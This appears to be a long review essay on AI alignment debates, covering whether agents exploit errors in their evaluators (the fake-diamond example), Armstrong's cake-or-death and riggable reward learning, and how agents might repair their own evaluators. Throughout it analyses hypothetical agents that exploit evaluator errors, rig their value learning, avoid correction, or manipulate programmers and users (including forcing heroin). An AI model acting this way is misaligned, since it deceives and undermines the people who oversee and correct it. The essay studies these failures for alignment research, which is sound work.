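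To learn how to get more diamonds after training, the AI might look up the word "diamond", ask a jeweller, or read about the stones in engagement rings. The answers will mostly concern real diamonds. Fakes are made by a different process, and a failed attempt to make a diamond may produce junk but won't produce a batch of fakes, so the AI would have to set out to make them. The defender also expects each real diamond the AI finds to sharpen its concept of diamonds and its search for them.

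This account of where an agent's first ideas come from is reasonable, but it is less convincing once the agent starts to economise. An AI that doesn't care about the difference between diamonds and fakes can ask how to make clear, hard, brilliant stones for less money, without asking about fakes specifically. That is an obvious question for anyone who makes such stones, and any jeweller can answer it with cubic zirconia, a cheap substitute that looks much like diamond. Whether the AI takes the suggestion depends on whether its values exclude cubic zirconia. The defender's account gives some reason to hope that they do, but the objector assumes that they don't.

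The defender granted that if the system as a whole can't tell fakes from the real thing, someone could fool it into making fakes, but still saw no reason why it would prefer them. It would prefer them because they are easier to make, as the objector pointed out.

### A planner compares many plans

The objector thought the defender was imagining a rather dim agent. An agent that repeats what worked before may never think of fakes, but a capable one comes up with new ideas and compares them. Nikola Tesla's picture of the world didn't include a three-phase motor until he invented one, but he knew enough about electricity and magnetism to work out that it was possible. Likewise, someone who wants money and can think of opening a print shop is close to thinking of printing banknotes.

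The objector's other example is someone who cares a great deal about saving lives. This person imagines copying people's minds into a computer, where they could live together in a pleasant simulated world, and decides that they would still count as alive. It follows that helping people freeze their heads, so that somebody can upload them later, would save many lives. If we think of evolution as a designer who wanted humans to spread their genes, this is a bizarre loophole, since an uploaded person has no genes. The person's concern for life also developed entirely among people with biological bodies. Yet nothing in the person's reflection about what to think prevents the idea from coming up, and there is no reason it should, because the idea is good by the person's own values.

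The example is good evidence that reflective agents think of far-fetched ways to satisfy their values, but weaker evidence that they act on them. Few people who want to save lives spend their money on freezing heads, perhaps because they doubt that uploading will ever work or that the copy would be the same person. In the terms used above, p and q are both low. Freezing a head also isn't cheap, and the uploading case lacks the huge difference in price that the diamond case stipulates.

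The defender accepted that a smart agent could think of plans like these and denied only that it would particularly want to carry them out. Evaluators make many kinds of error, and the defender saw no reason to expect an agent to favor the ones its designers would regret. The objector replied that some errors attract the agent more than others. The agent ignores anything its evaluator wrongly rates as worthless, but if the evaluator wrongly rates something as wonderful and it is also easy to produce, plans to produce it will rate conspicuously high whenever the agent compares plans.

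They also disagreed about whether limits on the agent's thinking could help. The objector compared the fakes to 1,000 needles in a haystack. Blocking certain thoughts might leave only five needles within the agent's reach, but a good searcher would still be going through the hay. The objector doubted that a learned habit of avoiding certain places would carry over to new situations any better than the evaluator does. The agent might learn to avoid one type of fake that was possible during training and then discover another type that wasn't.

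The defender answered that the agent is looking for diamonds, not needles, and that how many fakes it meets depends on where it looks. The defender saw no reason to call limiting the search a patch over a defect, since every useful search leaves out most possibilities. This reply works if something about diamonds keeps drawing the agent to the right places. But if only the score of the resulting plan guides the search, the agent will go wherever the scores are high.

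### Does the planner aim at its evaluator?

Both users eventually agreed that this was their main disagreement. The objector pictured a planner that uses its knowledge of the world to find whatever raises the evaluator's score. The defender pictured a general-purpose tool that the agent gives a goal, such as finding a route to the bar, getting something to eat, or winning a promotion. The tool returns a plan, which the agent may reject as too strange or extreme. An agent could give it the goal "get the highest possible score from my evaluator", but the defender didn't see why it normally would. In the defender's picture, the evaluator forecasts how well things will go, and the agent's goals are about the world.

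Another participant in the discussion gave examples of systems that don't pursue the objective that shaped them. GPT-3, an early language model, was trained extensively to predict text, but if you ask it to choose its own training material, it doesn't pick the most predictable text. People learn partly by reducing errors in their predictions of what they will see, yet they don't spend their lives in dark rooms, where nothing would surprise them.

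The objector accepted this as a point about rewards. An agent that aimed at its reward would either make real diamonds, because its trainers reward those, or seize control of the reward. But the objector was worried about the evaluator that the agent consults when comparing plans. The examples don't directly address that worry, because GPT-3 doesn't choose between plans by consulting its training score, nor does a person by consulting their prediction error.

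The two sides made more progress when they named particular designs. One of the objector's examples predicts possible futures and selects among them with the formula

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where h is a possible future, U(h) is its score, and the sum covers all possible futures. T is a small number that sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Take T = 50 and use the earlier numbers. A future with 200 diamonds is then about seven times as likely to be selected as one with 100, since e² ≈ 7.4. A future with 10,000 fakes is about 10⁸⁵ times as likely as the one with 200 diamonds. As T approaches zero, the method turns into exhaustive search.

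The defender conceded that this agent would need an evaluator without exploitable errors, but thought nobody should build it, because scoring every future is infeasible and risky. The objector answered that with some models of the world, an agent can get the same result without listing the futures one by one, and that a neural network might approximate the result in other cases. Both agreed that the defence does not apply to this design.

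| Design | Objector | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Tries out many sequences of actions in a model of the world and takes the one with the best score | aims at its evaluator | agrees |
| Selects futures with the formula above | aims at its evaluator | agrees, but thinks it a bad design |
| One network chooses actions, and a separate evaluator's scores train it | learns much of what the evaluator favours, including its errors | learned from the scores but doesn't aim at them |
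| One network chooses actions and thoughts, and rewards train it directly | less exposed to an evaluator's errors, but slow to learn | doesn't aim at scores |

The third design, "actor-critic" learning, is the most interesting because the two sides knew how it worked and still disagreed. The defender argued that the network that chooses actions responds to features of the situation that led to good results in training, not to a prediction of the evaluator's score. If the agent never made counterfeit money in training, the evaluator never scored the result, so its error about counterfeits could not have shaped the network.

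The objector imagined an evaluator that overrates blue diamonds. Whenever the agent obtains one, training slightly over-strengthens whatever led to it, and the network comes to value blueness. Later the agent finds a bucket of blue paint and paints its diamonds. The network won't have copied all of the evaluator's errors, but the objector saw no reason why the parts it failed to copy would be the mistaken ones.

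These arguments can both be correct because they concern different errors. An error that affects scores during training changes the network, for example by producing the taste for blue, but an error about something the agent never met doesn't change it in this way. Fakes are somewhere in between, because the agent may never have met one, but fakes could share the features it learned to like in diamonds, such as clarity and hardness.

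An agent might also change as it matures. One reader of Turner's essays gave the example of a person who dislikes spiders and accepts a bet to spend the night in a haunted house. Seeing or thinking of spiders triggers the dislike, but the person never pictures the night in detail, so the dislike doesn't stop them from accepting, and in the morning there is a spider on their nose. Someone who has studied their own reactions and concluded "I want to avoid spiders" can check the plan for spiders before agreeing to it. The reader expected advanced agents to treat all their values this way, working out what each one is for and then pursuing it deliberately, even in situations that would never have triggered the original reaction. The defender doubted that this replaces the original reactions, since the dislike of spiders is still what makes the person care about the result of the check.

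If agents do develop like this, whether the diamond-maker would value cubic zirconia depends largely on what it concludes about itself. It might decide that it wants carbon crystals, which would exclude cubic zirconia, or clear and brilliant stones, which would include it. The objects it collected in training fit both conclusions.

### How pure must a diamond be?

In the three-option case, diamonds and fakes are clearly distinct. Shah described a case where they aren't in the exchange with cfoster0. An AI that values diamonds has fleets of factories, and it thinks of a process that would use less energy but leave some impurities in the stones. It isn't sure how much impurity a diamond can contain before it stops being a diamond. With so many factories, even a 0.001 percent improvement is very large in absolute terms. If they make a trillion diamonds, for example, it means another ten million.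 So the AI spends some time thinking about what a diamond is.

Shah pointed out that one could describe this as an attack and a defence. When the AI plans for greater efficiency, it is in effect searching for errors in its concept of a diamond, and it also has to work to protect the concept from them. This sounds much like the conflict that Turner's essays describe in grader-optimizers, so Shah asked how the two differed.

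Cfoster0 answered that the wish to make diamonds guides both the search for savings and the thinking about purity, and that no part of the AI is trying to trick another. If a saving seems doubtful, the AI can look for one that isn't. It might also reason that 99.9 percent purity is acceptable, but that it should first find a way to commit to never lowering the threshold again. Cfoster0 guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would end up accepting roughly the level of impurity it had regarded as normal when it first formed the concept.

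The commitment matters because small concessions add up. If each concession lets an AI make stones 0.1 percent less pure than its last ones, its stones will be less than half diamond after 693 concessions. This can happen without the AI ever wanting to make a fake. Cfoster0's AI avoids this by foreseeing where the concessions lead and judging the result by its present values, as Turner argues a reflective agent will. His argument is strong in this case because the AI itself would object to the final product.

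But the AI will protect only the concept it has, so if that concept was too loose to begin with, it will stay too loose. The designers may not have a precise definition of diamond themselves, since natural diamonds usually contain some impurities, and traces of boron make some of them blue. Another of Turner's readers thought this kind of vagueness was the main problem with training an AI to value people. Such an AI would need an opinion on whether uploading someone kills them, or whether it is enough to keep people alive in a coma, and the reader didn't believe training would reliably settle such questions the way its designers would want.

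### Who decides what counts as a trick?

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, argued that Turner's essays removed the conflict only by leaving out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, as the programmer understands them, and could build either an AI that aims for a grader's high scores or one that values diamonds directly. The first will exploit differences between the programmer's understanding of diamonds and the grader's, and the second will exploit differences between the programmer's understanding and its own. To the programmer, both AIs will seem to have found a loophole, but the one that values diamonds directly will think it has found a brilliant new way to make lots of them.

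Byrnes therefore pointed out that the agent itself decides which inputs are fooling inputs. Turner's claim that reflective agents avoid them covers only inputs that the agent would regard as fooling. Turner later wrote that the apparent disagreement with Byrnes came from unclear writing, and changed one of the essays to say that an agent is a grader-optimizer only if the grader's score is its main or only aim. This settles which agents the term applies to, but it doesn't affect Byrnes's point that the agent decides which inputs are fooling.

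It also explains how a safety problem can look like an attack when nobody is attacking, which had puzzled DragonGod. One reply to DragonGod described a role-playing game whose organiser wrote the rules hoping for epic battles full of clever tactics. The players discover that under these rules, a mixture of bread, garlic and a basic healing potion causes an enormous explosion that kills every enemy. They are just playing well and mean the organiser no harm, but the rules still have to withstand their ingenuity.

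Turner answered a similar objection, which held that any agent with slightly different values is in effect searching for plans that it rates higher than its designers would. Turner pointed out that a child who likes mocha, and whose parent likes latte, isn't searching for drinks that the child rates higher than the parent does. Different values don't always lead to conflict, and the child's mocha doesn't prevent the parent from having a latte. But the AI can't spend the same money on both fakes and diamonds. Turner accepted that an AI that wanted paperclips would look for plans that are bad for people, but didn't consider this an instance of the optimizer's curse. Turner was right, because an agent that suffers from the curse is disappointed by what it gets, and the AI with 10,000 fakes is not.

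### What the case refutes

The case shows that errors in an agent's values can do harm even if the agent reliably avoids being tricked. It doesn't refute Turner's argument, which is about what the agent itself would count as errors. The AI in the case acts as that argument describes when it declines the simulation. The case also assumes, rather than shows, that training will produce an AI that values fakes. The defender may be right that an AI with enough experience of real diamonds would come to exclude fakes, but that would be due to its training.

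Turner's third essay also argues that designers don't need an evaluator that grades every conceivable plan correctly, and the worked example is consistent with much of this claim. The evaluator can be wrong about any number of things that cost more than a diamond without affecting what the AI researches, but it has to be roughly right about things the AI could learn to make very cheaply. That list is much shorter than a list of everything, but the designers would have to know what a capable AI will be able to make, and the AI's own research keeps adding to the list. If the cost of a fake fell to 0.001, an AI that was 99.9 percent sure that fakes are worthless would still choose to research them.

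The case leaves out another option. An AI with such doubts could try to find out whether fakes count before it researches either diamonds or fakes.

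## Inquiry into one's own values, honest and rigged

An AI that doubts whether fakes satisfy its values has to act on those values while it is still finding out what they are. It therefore has a stake in the answer, because some answers would make its job much easier. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses the term "motivated value selection" for when an agent lets its present values steer what it will come to value. If the agent learns by asking people questions, it could ask the people most likely to give the answer it wants, or wait until they are tired. It could also choose which examples to generalise from. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, so the agent could use whichever case suits it.

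### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can either make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death counts as 1 if its goal is the right one and 0 otherwise. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer, whose answer will settle which goal is right.

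If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it learns which is right and either makes one cake or causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Asking is therefore worth 0.5.

An agent can easily get this sum wrong. Suppose it still gives both goals equal weight when it imagines what it will do after hearing the answer. Then it values the cake at only 0.5 and the three deaths at 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Since that is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing the deaths without asking, it decides not to ask.

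This agent judges the future by its present values, the same method that protected the diamond-maker from the hostile mind. But the diamond-maker expected to be misled, while this agent expects the programmer to be right. It should therefore already value a cake at 1 in any future where the programmer says "cake". An agent that ignores what it now thinks each answer would show will treat every lesson as an attempt to mislead it.

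In a second version, the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, even if the agent calculates correctly, because until it asks, it remains half convinced that it should value death. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give something up to hear the programmer say "cake".

Armstrong's cure is to apply the trust condition to goals. For every candidate goal u and every action a,

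average of [probability that u is right, after a] = probability that u is right, now.

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that knows it will be told that cake is the right choice must already believe it, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

In a third version, the agent meets this condition but still avoids learning about its values. It can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but it won't know which thing is easier to make until just before it acts. It plans to make three of whichever is easier, for an expected value of 1.5. Then it learns that a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder one is the right goal. After hearing this it would make one of the right thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids the source. Its probability that cake is the right goal is one half before the news and averages one half afterwards, as the condition requires.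 But its probability that cake is the right goal given that cake is easier falls from one half to zero. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact. He concedes that nobody knows how to design such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

An agent that met the requirement would want to learn about its values only to make better decisions. If it had no way to affect the world, it wouldn't care whether it learned about them.

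Armstrong also describes a cruder method, which compensates the agent for having its values changed. If its utility function changes from u to v, its new utility is

v − (expected v if the change goes through) + (expected u if the change fails).

The agent expects no net gain or loss from the change, so it neither resists nor seeks it. But until the change comes, it acts purely for u and would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in u. A diamond-maker built this way wouldn't stop its designers from correcting its view of fakes, but it wouldn't ask them for the correction either.

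### Asking a parent about a career

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. They represent a goal as a reward function, which scores a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. They define a learning process as any rule that takes such a history and gives a probability for each candidate reward function. This definition includes processes that few people would call learning. *Rigged reward learning* describes a domestic robot with a switch that tells it whether its goal is to tidy or to cook. Cooking earns more reward on average, so the robot may itself set the switch to cooking.

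In the main example from 2020, a child wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker goal gives a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Whether this is an honest inquiry depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Kind of learning |
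|---|---|
| They would give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

Learning is unriggable if the agent's choices make no difference to the goal it ends up with on average. More exactly, let π be a policy, h a complete history and R a reward function. The learning is unriggable if

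Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R

is the same reward function for every π, from the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. The child in the last row can pick a career by picking a parent, so this sum depends on whom the child asks.

Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine how likely each goal is to be right and the agent only finds out about those facts. If μ stands for a way the world might be, this means that

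P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In the first row, the parents already agree, and asking either of them reveals what they agree on. The middle row fails this test. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child becomes certain of banking by asking the mother, or of medicine by asking the father. For both answers to be correct, banking and medicine would each have to be the right goal in that world, and no fact about the world could make both true.

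Armstrong and colleagues proved that all uninfluenceable learning is unriggable. If the facts determine the goal, the agent's actions can't change the average goal over what the facts might be. They also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average goal after every history, and so leads to the same best behaviour.

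The facts in this construction can be strange. For the middle row, the right goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward in the world where both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture of the two rewards in the worlds where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the average of the right goals in those two worlds is exactly the banker reward. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody would say that the child was asking about goals like these.

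Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or as black, and its goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it wants its opponent to win. Reversing the goal doesn't change the probability that it ends up wanting white to win, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and then loses.

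### Accepting a loss on every goal

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse than another by every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. The child scores asking the mother at 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father at 1, so it asks the mother. Asking the father would have scored higher on the banker goal, by 10 to 9, and on the doctor goal, by 1 to 0. The child misses this because it scores each option by the goal that option would give it.

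A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a grimmer example. An AI can ask someone whether they would like to try heroin, or give it to them without asking. If it gives them heroin, it will see their ecstasy and adopt a goal under which giving is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, they will say no, and it will adopt a goal under which giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 under both goals, but the AI judges each action by the goal it would adopt after taking it, so it compares 5 for giving with 1 for asking and gives them the heroin.

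The commenter suggested letting the agent choose actions using its current estimate of the goal and update that estimate only afterwards. With equal weight on the two goals, giving heroin would score 2 and asking would score 4, so the agent would ask. But an agent that always planned this way would see no benefit in learning about its goal. The cake-or-death agent that gets the sum wrong has the same problem.

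Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with unriggable learning never accepts a sure loss on every candidate goal if it follows the policy it rates best. An agent with riggable learning may also avoid such losses with its actual goals, but one can always replace those goals with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that its best policy does accept a sure loss on all of them.

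### Three ways to go wrong in a small grid

The researchers then turned the career example into a grid of twelve squares. A robot starts one step south of a pile of money and one step north of a stethoscope, with the father one step to its west and the mother two steps to its east. The money is worth 10 on the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 on the doctor goal, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The robot adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives each goal half the weight.

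They trained this robot by trial and error, repeating the training 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents. They compared it with a second robot, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the robot went straight to her. They counted the mother's answer as correct, so the second robot has the right goal by stipulation.

| What the parents would say | What the first robot does | Score it expects | True score | Second robot's score |
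|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the robot asks a pointless question. It knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. The visit takes four extra turns, so the robot loses 0.4 on either goal.

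In the second row, the robot chooses not to ask either parent, because either answer would commit it to the stethoscope, which is worth at most 1. While the robot stays undecided, the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The money is worthless under the correct goal, so the robot has only used up a turn.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, which averages 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then it collects the wrong thing and scores −0.3. The true average is 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45.

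The grid illustrates the theorems and is only weak evidence of how often real systems would behave like this, since the researchers gave the first robot its faulty rule. But the robot learned on its own, by trial and error, to avoid the question and to pick the nearer parent.

### What the mother would have said

The second robot uses a remedy that works for any learning process. If you tell an AI to pursue the goal that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If you tell it to pursue whatever goal will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. The remedy is like telling it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if you had never switched it on. It can still write its own note, but that note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

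In general, designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the right goal in each possible world as the one the agent would have learned by following π₀ there:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

What the agent really does has no effect on the right-hand side, so the learning is uninfluenceable.

To use this remedy, designers have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. They would also have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

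A learning process can also be uninfluenceable but useless. *Reward function learning the learning process* adds an infant who answers at random to a grid like the one above. "Ask the infant and obey", "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and "never learn anything" are all uninfluenceable.

Whether learning is riggable depends on what the agent can do, and that may change. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a program that gets a reward for admitting users to the private part of a forum if they know the password. If the program can only send a request for the password, it can't affect who knows it, but if it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them in. A proof that a learning process is safe therefore covers only the abilities the agent had at the time.

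### An honest price for the answer

Once the fake-diamond AI has learned to make fakes for 0.1 each, its budget will buy 10,000 fakes or 100 diamonds. Let its credence q that fakes count be 0.06. If it acts on this credence, it makes fakes, for an expected value of 0.06 × 10,000 = 600. If it first settles whether they count, it makes fakes when they do and diamonds when they don't, for

0.06 × 10,000 + 0.94 × 100 = 694.

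The answer is worth 94, and the AI would give up as much as 13.5 percent of its budget to get it. So an honest inquirer has a reason to ask, even though it expects to learn that fakes are worthless.

For other credences, the answer is worth 100(1 − q) if q is at least 0.01 and 9,900q if q is lower. It is worth most, 99, when q is 0.01 and the AI is indifferent between the two plans. At q = 0.5, where the AI is most uncertain, the answer is worth only 50, because the AI would risk far more by giving up the fakes than by making them.

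The AI does even better if it asks whether fakes count before choosing its research. If q is 0.06 and the AI can't settle the question, research on diamonds and research on fakes each have an expected gain of 50. If it can settle the question first without giving anything up, it will research fakes when they count, for a gain of 990, and diamonds when they don't, for a gain of 50. Its expected gain is then 106.4. If it researched fakes first and asked only after succeeding, its expected gain would be 59.4.

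An AI that asks first will therefore research diamonds 94 percent of the time. This improves on the three-option case, but the improvement depends on the AI having doubts and on the inquiry being honest.

### Choosing which arguments to consider

An agent can rig its own values by deciding what to think about, without involving parents or programmers. *Proper value learning through indifference* notes that an agent could push its values in the direction it prefers just by choosing the order in which it processes evidence.

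Suppose the diamond-maker's values settle permanently on the conclusion of the first good argument it considers. One argument starts from what people enjoy about diamonds and concludes that any clear, brilliant stone will do. Another starts from chemistry and concludes that only carbon will do. If the AI knows both conclusions in advance, it is in the same position as the child whose parents disagree. The argument from enjoyment leads to 10,000 stones that it will value, and the argument from chemistry leads to 100.

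The agent would use up much of its budget to be persuaded that fakes count. Suppose that working through the first argument takes 900 of its budget of 1,000. The remaining 100 buys 1,000 fakes, which is more than the 694 it expects from an honest inquiry. Yet it could have skipped the argument and spent 990 on fakes and 10 on one diamond. It would then have done better whether fakes count (9,901 to 1,000) or not (1 to 0).

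The other failures in the grid also have counterparts. If every argument the AI could consider would end with it rejecting fakes, it would refuse to think about the question, because it expects 600 if it stays in doubt and 100 if it rejects them. If it already knew that an argument would convince it that fakes count, it would still have to go through the argument step by step before its values changed, just as the robot had to walk to the mother.

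The definitions and theorems also apply to thinking, because they work the same way whether an "action" moves a robot or begins a train of thought. They cover any agent whose goal depends on which thoughts it has actually had, provided it scores its options by the goal it will end up with and can assign probabilities to the conclusions it might reach.

The comparison with asking a parent is looser. In the model, an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so it learns only from outside. A person may also learn by thinking through what they already know. The robot gains nothing by visiting the mother if it knows her answer, but a person with a hunch about where an argument leads can gain a good deal by going through it, because the argument may contain a mistake. So it is harder to tell a pointless question from a useful one when an agent is asking itself.

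### Can a single mind rig itself?

Shah doubted that a well-designed agent would rig its inquiry. In the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he pointed out that rigging requires both an estimator that infers the goal by a fixed rule and an actor that understands the world better and tries to maximise whatever the estimator reports. The actor can then exploit information the estimator lacks. A single agent that used all its knowledge for both jobs, and treated its goal as fixed but unknown, would have to obey the averaging condition. It might still wrongly conclude that someone wants heroin, but it wouldn't try to reach that conclusion.

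Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the goal itself can still give an AI a reason for the same conduct. Suppose the AI's goal is to cause deaths if the programmer says "death" and to bake cakes if the programmer says "cake". This is a single, fixed goal, and an AI that understands it perfectly still has a reason to make the programmer say "death". Some sensible goals have the same form. If an operation would help a patient but needs the patient's consent, a surgeon who cares about the patient will try to get that consent.

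Armstrong's other example is a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most people wouldn't mind an AI gently persuading this person to try them, but would object to it forcing heroin on someone who would then want more. A sufficiently persuasive AI might draw little distinction between arguing and forcing, unless its designers have told it how to judge such changes in what people want.

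Shah agreed that a bad starting assumption could lead an AI to do such things, but said his point was only about rigging. Armstrong accepted that he had misread Shah, and warned that an AI that can influence the programmer can rig a rule that looks like ordinary learning from evidence, such as "start at 50-50 between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says".

The diamond-maker with the two arguments is divided in Shah's sense. It knows in advance how each argument will turn out, but this knowledge doesn't affect its values until it has gone through the argument. A more unified mind would see that if an argument will convince it whether or not fakes count, being convinced is no evidence that they do. That reasoning assumes there is a fact about whether they count.

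### Is there an answer to find?

If the question is what the designers meant by "diamond", it has an answer, at least where they meant something definite, and the AI can ask them. But an agent may take its own reflection as the standard, so that fake diamonds count if it would decide that they do after thinking about it properly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of view, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism", in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). It holds that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value.

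Carlsmith had regarded this view as roughly his best guess, but he worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive. It may be circular because the diamond-maker, for example, may need to know what it values before it can decide which changes to its thinking count as improvements. It may be indeterminate because several improved versions of the AI might disagree about whether to accept fakes. It may be too passive because an agent can't always defer to the self it would become, and at some point has to choose. Carlsmith doubts that the view can provide a privileged standard of value, and thinks that people can decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves.

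The definitions from 2020 make the problem of indeterminacy more precise. Suppose the AI would reach the same verdict on fakes in whatever order it considered the arguments. Then the verdict was already a fact about the AI before it began, and the inquiry is uninfluenceable. Its choice of thoughts affects only how soon it finds the answer. People disagree about whether reflection on values generally works this way. Nate Soares's view is that there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", which would make it unimportant who does the reflecting. A comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* defends this view against someone who had called it "literally false".

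If the order of the arguments does matter, the AI could use the counterfactual remedy. Before finding out where any of the arguments lead, it could commit to the verdict it would reach after considering twenty particular arguments in a particular order. What that verdict would be is a fact the AI can't rig. But a different list would have led to a different verdict, and the AI may have no reason, by its own standards, to prefer either one.

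Whether one order is the right one affects whether asking is worth anything. Suppose that 6 percent of the reasonable orders lead the AI to accept fakes and the rest lead it to reject them. If one order is right and the AI doesn't know which, its credence that it should accept fakes is 0.06, and learning the answer is worth 94 diamonds. If no order is better than any other, the AI might treat the 6 percent as the answer and value each fake at 0.06 of a diamond. It would then have nothing left to find out and would make 10,000 fakes.

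## Looking for errors in order to repair them

An agent that asks whether fake diamonds should count is looking for a mistake in its own evaluator. Turner's main argument is about avoiding such mistakes, but an agent that only avoided them would never fix them. One commenter on Turner's essays saw two ways to reduce the risk that a search finds a plan that fools you. You can limit the search, or improve your evaluator so that a wider search becomes safe.

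In the earlier example with one fooling input per thousand plans, an agent that learned to recognise the fooling inputs could score 10,000 plans instead of about a hundred. The average worth of its choice would then rise from about 1.6 to 2.72.

### Better by what standard?

Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, asked what standard an agent would use to improve its evaluator. Hebbar suggested that the agent is loyal to an idealized utility function, which its evaluator only approximates. Suppose the evaluator has to score the plan "score a great many plans and carry out the one with the highest score". It can infer that some plans must score far above their ideal utility and that the search would probably select one of them. It therefore gives the search a low score, and the agent doesn't run it. For the same reason, the evaluator would give a high score to replacing itself with an evaluator that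 it judged to be a better approximation.

An evaluator that would be fooled by a plan can still correctly judge the search that finds it. To judge the search, the evaluator needs to know only how likely the search is to turn up an input that fools it, so it doesn't have to consider the details that make a particular plan appealing.

Turner liked this as a description of someone who cares about their family and knows that they will misjudge some plans for helping them. But Turner denied that people also have an idealized utility function separate from their shards, and held that there are only the shards. For example, one small part of valuing candy might be an influence that makes a person's mouth water when they hear the word. Someone who lost that influence would still value candy, and Turner didn't think it made sense to call the set of influences perfect either with it or without it.

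Another, more practical objection in the comments was that people don't know what their idealized utility function is, so it is unclear what trying to approximate it would mean. The commenter who raised this believed in fooling inputs simply because they had done things that seemed like good ideas and later regretted them.

An agent can do without the ideal if it has another standard that can differ from its present score and that it will follow when the two differ. A cook without perfect scales can still discover that the kitchen scales read high by weighing an unopened bag of sugar and checking the label. In the earlier notation, the agent needs some access to E′, the score it would give if it understood how its present score arose. That is enough for Hebbar's account, but it gives the agent a reason to repair only what is an error by its own standards, so an agent whose E′ gives fakes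 full value has nothing to repair.

### Evidence that an evaluator is wrong

Regret is a conflict between foresight and hindsight. A participant in the same discussion suggested that an agent has one way of estimating how good a plan will be and another of judging how good it was. An investor may underestimate the chance of losing a client's money. Someone else may be right that they will drink a cup of coffee but wrong that they will like it. Regret can reveal both mistakes, which are errors by the agent's own standards. It doesn't reveal errors by the designers' standards if the agent's hindsight contains the same errors. For example, the program that drove its boat in circles would have valued its score as highly afterwards as before.

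Regret also comes only after the agent has acted, so the agent can't regret a mistake that kills it. Good plans sometimes fail too, so the agent has to look for patterns across many results.

An agent can notice an error before it acts if its methods of judging an option disagree. If a person's gut feeling favours a job offer and a list of pros and cons doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Such disagreements mostly reveal errors by the agent's own standards, but they can also reveal an error by its designers' standards if one of the methods happens to preserve a distinction the designers cared about. A diamond-maker that identifies diamonds by both sparkle and hardness will get conflicting results for cubic zirconia, which sparkles but is softer than diamond, though it can't tell from the conflict alone which test its designers would trust.

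Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one fooling input in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they learned from the same examples, both might miss nearly one in ten.

Other people can reveal both kinds of error. An agent can learn about mistakes it hasn't made yet by watching others fall for propaganda. Its designers can also tell it that they didn't mean to include fakes, which it may have no other way to learn. But an agent that values fakes in full will treat this as a fact about its designers and go on valuing them. The commenter who wrote about regret would talk to other people "selectively". That is sensible because some people are misleading, but an agent that picks its advisers can also rig the advice.

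### Using the evaluator to judge itself

The agent uses its evaluator to decide how seriously to take this evidence about the evaluator itself. If it checks that decision, it uses the evaluator again.

This is harmless if the error doesn't affect the check. Someone who always underestimates how long jobs will take can compare ten estimates with ten finishing times, because this bias doesn't stop them from reading a clock. Repairs can then build on one another. If each version of an evaluator finds and repairs half of the errors that remain, ten rounds will remove 99.9 percent of the original errors.

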